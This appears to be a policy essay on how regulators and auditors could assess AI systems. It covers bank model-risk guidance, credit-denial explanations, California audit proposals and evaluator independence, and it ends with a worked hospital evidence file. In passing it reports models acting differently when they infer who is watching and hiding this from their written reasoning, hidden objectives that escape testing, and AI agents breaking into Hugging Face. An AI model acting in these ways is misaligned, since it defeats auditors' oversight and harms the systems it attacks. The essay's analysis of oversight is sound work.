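US bank supervisors have moved away from detailed expectations. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from faulty or misused models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional statistical models, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends checking whether a model's design is sound and comparing its results with actual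 outcomes.

The guidance isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers, and the agencies won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* notes that supervisors can still act when poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law. The agencies also plan to ask the industry for information about its use of AI, including generative models.

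The exclusion leaves a gap when a bank combines both kinds of model. Suppose a language model reads payslips and passes the income figures to a conventional credit-scoring model. The guidance covers only the credit-scoring model. But a misread payslip would distort the score however well the bank had validated that model, so a sensible bank would test the two together.

Lenders have a firmer duty when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle the applicant to the specific main reasons. A statement that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

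This comes closer than Article 86 to requiring faithful explanations. A lender must identify the factors that actually drove the decision, though it doesn't have to trace a circuit inside the model. With a scoring formula, it can calculate which factors lowered the score most. If a language model made the decision, the lender would have to run it repeatedly, changing one factor at a time, as the benefits agency would.

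The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in a 2023 circular that lenders can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason for their decision. Auditors should base their findings on the regulation itself, because the bureau can withdraw a circular without changing the lender's duty.

### Laws about catastrophic risk

Several newer US measures mention safety reports and outside audits, but most of them concern much rarer and larger harms than those a hospital or benefits agency would usually face. California's SB 53, one of the laws that Seth and Sankarapu rated red for its audit gap, requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also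 concerns severe harm from the most capable models.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so regulators can't enforce it.

A benefits tool that wrongly refused 1,000 people a year would cause hardship but would fall well outside California's definition. An agency can read a developer's safety report for background on the underlying model, but it should still ask its supplier for the error rate on benefit claims.

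## How could explanations of model behaviour inform policy?

Current rules mostly let companies choose their own evidence, so regulators can still decide how much weight to give explanations of a model's behaviour. Some proposals would add them to ordinary tests, while others would improve the checks, records and research that good explanations depend on.

### Limiting what tests can prove

Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state what behavioural tests can and can't establish. Under such a law, a supplier could file a marked sample of claims as proof of an error rate, but not as proof that its model has no hidden objective, because such an objective might not show during testing. Alex Mallen, who studies AI risks at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results mean much outside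 the settings tested.

Strict wording could make useful tests look worthless, a risk that Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. It could also leave companies with a duty that no evidence can satisfy. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by requiring checkable claims. For example, they could replace "the tool has no hidden rule against foreign claimants" with "error rates for foreign and domestic claimants differ by less than one percentage point", which a large enough sample can confirm or refute.

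### Accepting evidence from inside as a supplement

Seth and Sankarapu would also let providers submit probes, ablations and before-and-after comparisons alongside their test results. The minimum scores would be set outside the contract between provider and evaluator, so the two couldn't agree on easier ones. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that by 2028 a company's EU filing could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit in a secure enclave. The best support for this is that deception probes have scored highly in tests.

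Evidence from inside a model can also mislead auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature that researchers labelled "word starts with the letter S". It was active on "stream", "send" and "stair", but often not on "short". An auditor who trusted the label would have wrongly expected the feature to be active every time on "short".

A regulator could limit the damage by treating such evidence as a reason for more tests, but never as a substitute for a marked sample. But a provider gains little from filing evidence that can only create more work, so few may volunteer it. The regulator could offer something in return, such as a smaller retest when the evidence correctly predicts which cases an update will affect.

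### Reproducing an explanation before filing it

Mahale's filing rule would allow an explanation into the official file only if most defensible analyses gave the same one. Seth and Sankarapu's proposed trial has a weaker check, because the evaluator reruns the provider's published code. That would catch fraud and some mistakes, but two teams that run the same code will usually find the same circuit. To test whether the explanation depends on the analyst's choices, the second team has to make its own choices.

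Reproducing an explanation of model behaviour takes specialists and access to the model, which are both scarce, and requiring it could leave useful but unfinished work undisclosed. A provider could still file an explanation that nobody has reproduced, as long as the provider labels it as such and nobody relies on it for approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a standard format for reporting what a company understands about its model's internals. That format could include who reproduced each finding and which choices they changed.

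### Checking again after an update

A model update can invalidate a monitoring method as well as a test score. In August 2026, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce reported that leading models adapt their behaviour to who they infer the user is. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would have lost the warning even if the audit procedure stayed the same.

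Retesting every version costs money and could delay urgent security fixes. To avoid that delay, the agency could install a fix at once and send more cases to caseworkers until the new results arrive. For a tool that only grants or refuses claims, much of the retest is cheap, because the agency keeps 1,000 marked claims secret from the supplier and reruns them after each update. It still needs a fresh random sample from time to time, because claims change too. Retesting a tool that writes free text costs more, since a specialist has to re-mark every summary whose facts have changed.

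### Stricter thresholds for more autonomy

Seth and Sankarapu note that current rules rarely distinguish systems that act on their own from those that only answer questions. A regulator could instead fix the harm it will tolerate and work out how reliable the tool has to be for each use. Suppose an agency accepts one uncaught error in 1,000 cases:

| How the agency uses the tool | Highest error rate the tool can have |
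|---|---|
| It drafts decisions, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors | 2.5 in 1,000 cases |
| It decides alone | 1 in 1,000 cases |
| It completes each case alone in 20 steps, and an error in any step spoils the result | About 1 in 20,000 steps |

A supplier could get the easiest threshold by calling its product an assistant and putting a person's name on every decision. The regulator should therefore base the threshold on the measured share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If they catch only 20%, the tool can make no more than 1.25 errors in 1,000 cases.

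Reliability is also hardest to measure in the systems that need the strictest thresholds. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many sources of variation. Testing whole cases helps, because 3,000 error-free cases would support the last row without testing every step separately. If nobody can run that test, the agency has a good reason to keep a person in charge.

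### Reporting incidents

A reporting system can collect failures that no tester thought of. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* summarises a June 2025 plan for a government-run system, like those in aviation and healthcare. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could report them voluntarily.

California already requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, but the threshold for what counts is high, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials how to include incidents in which developers lose control of a model. His request followed several attacks by AI agents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

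A short deadline for explaining a model failure could encourage companies to guess at the cause and then defend the guess. Regulators could ask for the facts first and the cause later, with evidence. The first report should record the exact model version, input and output, because nobody can test an explanation without them. These records would also let auditors try their methods on failures that occurred naturally rather than ones planted for testing.

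### Paying for the research

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends federal grants, prizes and tax credits for interpretability. It also recommends that agencies work with companies on specific security weaknesses and prefer more interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes work. The memo cites a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that reliably understanding a model's internals could take five to ten years. Companies may not fund basic research for that long if it brings no quick return.

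The research could also fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that neither tracing individual mechanisms nor reading broader patterns in the activations will ever give complete understanding, but it supports public funding because partial insight is useful. For that reason, grants to academics seem a reasonable bet.

A preference for buying more interpretable systems is harder to defend because it requires ranking systems by interpretability, which, by the memo's own account, nobody can easily do yet. Without a ranking, suppliers would have a reason to present impressive diagrams as evidence of interpretability.

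### Should lawmakers act now or wait?

If a law now required every provider to explain its model's decisions, companies would submit whatever explanations they could produce. In Mahale's experiment, different defensible analyses often led to contradictory explanations, so a company could submit the most flattering one and truthfully say that it had used a published method. A regulator without specialists couldn't dispute it. The public might also trust a tool more because its provider had officially filed an explanation.

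Waiting also has a drawback, because once a law accepts simple tests, later laws are likely to copy it. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" in which companies want to launch quickly, governments want their national industries to compete, and simple tests are easier to run than deep ones. They point to SB 1047, which would have required outside safety assessments and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and its successor, SB 53, relied on disclosure and incident reports instead.

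They present this as a reason to expect weak standards to persist, not as a proven cause. Later events in California partly contradict that expectation. About a year after SB 53 became law, and after a summer of attacks by AI agents, the state's advisers recommended mandatory outside audits. So a weak rule can change after a frightening incident. A benefits tool that wrongly refuses eligible people without attracting much attention is unlikely to cause that kind of alarm, so the danger of settling on weak evidence is probably greater for everyday uses.

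On balance, lawmakers should now require what any later explanation would need, such as stored model versions, decision records, notice of updates and access for auditors. They could postpone a duty to explain a model's internal workings and set a date to reconsider it. Seth and Sankarapu list results that would change their minds if they appeared within two or three years. These include ordinary tests routinely catching hidden objectives before release, and probes and ablations proving no better than good behavioural tests at spotting a misaligned model. Lawmakers could require the review to consider evidence on those points.

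### Licensed private auditors

Governments have few people who can do this work, so some proposals would give it to private organisations under public control. Scholl describes two such proposals in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, one from Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, and one from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

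In both proposals, the government decides what outcomes are acceptable and licenses independent verification organisations to check for them. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from one of these organisations and is protected from some legal liability. The government can withdraw an organisation's licence if the systems it certifies don't meet the standards. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator penalise developers.

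Supporters expect competition between the organisations to produce better tests, faster than a government department could. Freedman also argues that the arrangement separates technical findings from political decisions about what to allow. Scholl doubts this, because evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics.

Scholl's main objection concerns money, because AI developers could choose lenient auditors just as banks could choose lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to grade packages of loans, and if one wouldn't give the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty for a bad rating was years away and too small to threaten them. Some customers of AI developers might not mind lenient audits. In the benefits example, the benefits agency buys the tool,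 but claimants suffer most from its errors.

The threat of losing a licence is a partial answer, but it works only if the government can revoke one without leaving too few auditors. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few exist. There would also be few AI auditors at first. If a state licensed three and then revoked one licence, the other two auditors might not be able to take over the third's work.

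Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing their own. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. But auditors could compete on how well they find flaws instead of on price and speed. The licensing body could plant flaws in test models and assign more work to the auditors who find the most without raising false alarms.

Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warn of assessment schemes that miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. They cite a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change much. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all.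 No pressure* (2026) reports two more of the centre's criteria, that audit teams include experts in the relevant harms and that they examine the incentives inside a company as well as its technology. A team of only interpretability researchers could trace a circuit correctly without recognising that a missing blood thinner matters.

### Who pays, and who controls publication?

Evaluators depend on AI companies for contracts and for permission to return. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are careful because they want companies to let them back in. Free help can also create dependence. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The credits paid for a model from the same family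 as one that took part in the attack.

One solution is for companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants. Anthropic has endorsed this idea. The Federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them. This would make auditors less dependent on any single company, but the industry as a whole could still put pressure on a fund that relied on its money.

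Personal ties are harder to remove. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published its own independence standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which is hostile in tone, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. A regulator could close the employment gaps by requiring a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have assessed.

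More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and have the same access as the company's own safety staff. Amodei had already promised something close to this at Anthropic, including a right to publish. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". A regulator could settle disputes over redactions by reading the full version and deciding whether each one was justified.

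In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested when he promised "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can see some training data, source code and unreleased models, depending on the assessment. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

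Assessors' access to staff is also limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

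A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Staff who fear dismissal will tell auditors less, whichever account is correct.

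The voluntary White House accord doesn't settle these questions, though its deadlines are close. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the six companies will hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

### What California's experts recommended

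California's SB 813, passed in 2026, requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. Governor Newsom then ordered officials to speed this up and asked a group of four experts what else the state should do. The group's November report favours licensed auditors, as might be expected given that Hadfield was a member.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the recommendations. California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies, which answers much of Scholl's objection. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection. A surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors would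 fund a public computing service. The surcharge would make audits more expensive, so it makes sense only if companies can't buy fewer audits in response.

According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, auditors would carry out ongoing assessments and give the state their unredacted findings, but the public might see only an edited version.

None of this is binding unless the legislature approves it. The report also covers only catastrophic risk, not harms such as automated discrimination. It argues that a system of qualified auditors will make other harms easier to assess later. For now, a hospital or benefits agency would have to organise its own review.

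### An evidence file for a clinical summary tool

Suppose the hospital in the triage example asks for evidence about its summary tool, and the supplier makes five claims. All the figures below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence offered | What the reviewer should accept | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of summaries contain an error that would change a patient's priority | Doctors marked 500 random summaries and found one such error | The claim, for this hospital and this version | A model update, or six such errors in a monthly random sample of 200 |
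| Repeat runs give the same medicines, allergies and diagnoses for at least 95% of records | Five runs on each of 100 records, with changes in four records | A weaker claim of 91% | A model update, or changes in ten records when the hospital repeats the test |
| A probe detects omitted facts | AUROC of 0.94 on prepared summaries and 0.70 on the hospital's own | Its use to choose extra summaries for checking | A model update, or an AUROC below 0.60 on new summaries |
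| The tool omits medicines because it misreads scanned lists | A circuit diagram, and 50 records run with scanned and typed lists, with omissions in 18 and one | That scans cause omissions, but not that the circuit explains why | A model update, or frequent omissions from typed lists |
| The tool ignores nationality | Key facts changed in nine of 600 records when only nationality changed, and in eight when nothing did | That any effect on those facts is below about 1.5 percentage points | A model update, or a gap in error rates between groups |

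The hospital should draw the 500 records itself and pay the doctors who mark them. Otherwise the supplier could choose easy records or lenient markers.

The monthly limit of six errors allows for bad luck. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would reach it by chance about once every five years. If the rate rose to 5%, the monthly sample would reach the limit about 94% of the time. A rise to 3% would take about two months to detect on average, so a hospital that can't accept that delay needs a larger sample.

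The hospital doesn't need the supplier's circuit diagram to fix the problem with scanned lists, because staff can type the lists or copy the medicines directly from its prescribing system. The diagram might become useful if a second team, making its own analytical choices, found the same mechanism and used it to predict which other documents the tool would misread.

A hospital can sometimes keep using a tool after withdrawing a claim about it. If the first claim fails, nurses should stop using the summaries for triage until a new version passes. If the probe fails, the hospital can switch off the probe's alerts and keep the random checks. Before the tool goes live, the file should state these consequences and name the person who can stop the tool, preferably someone who had no part in buying it.
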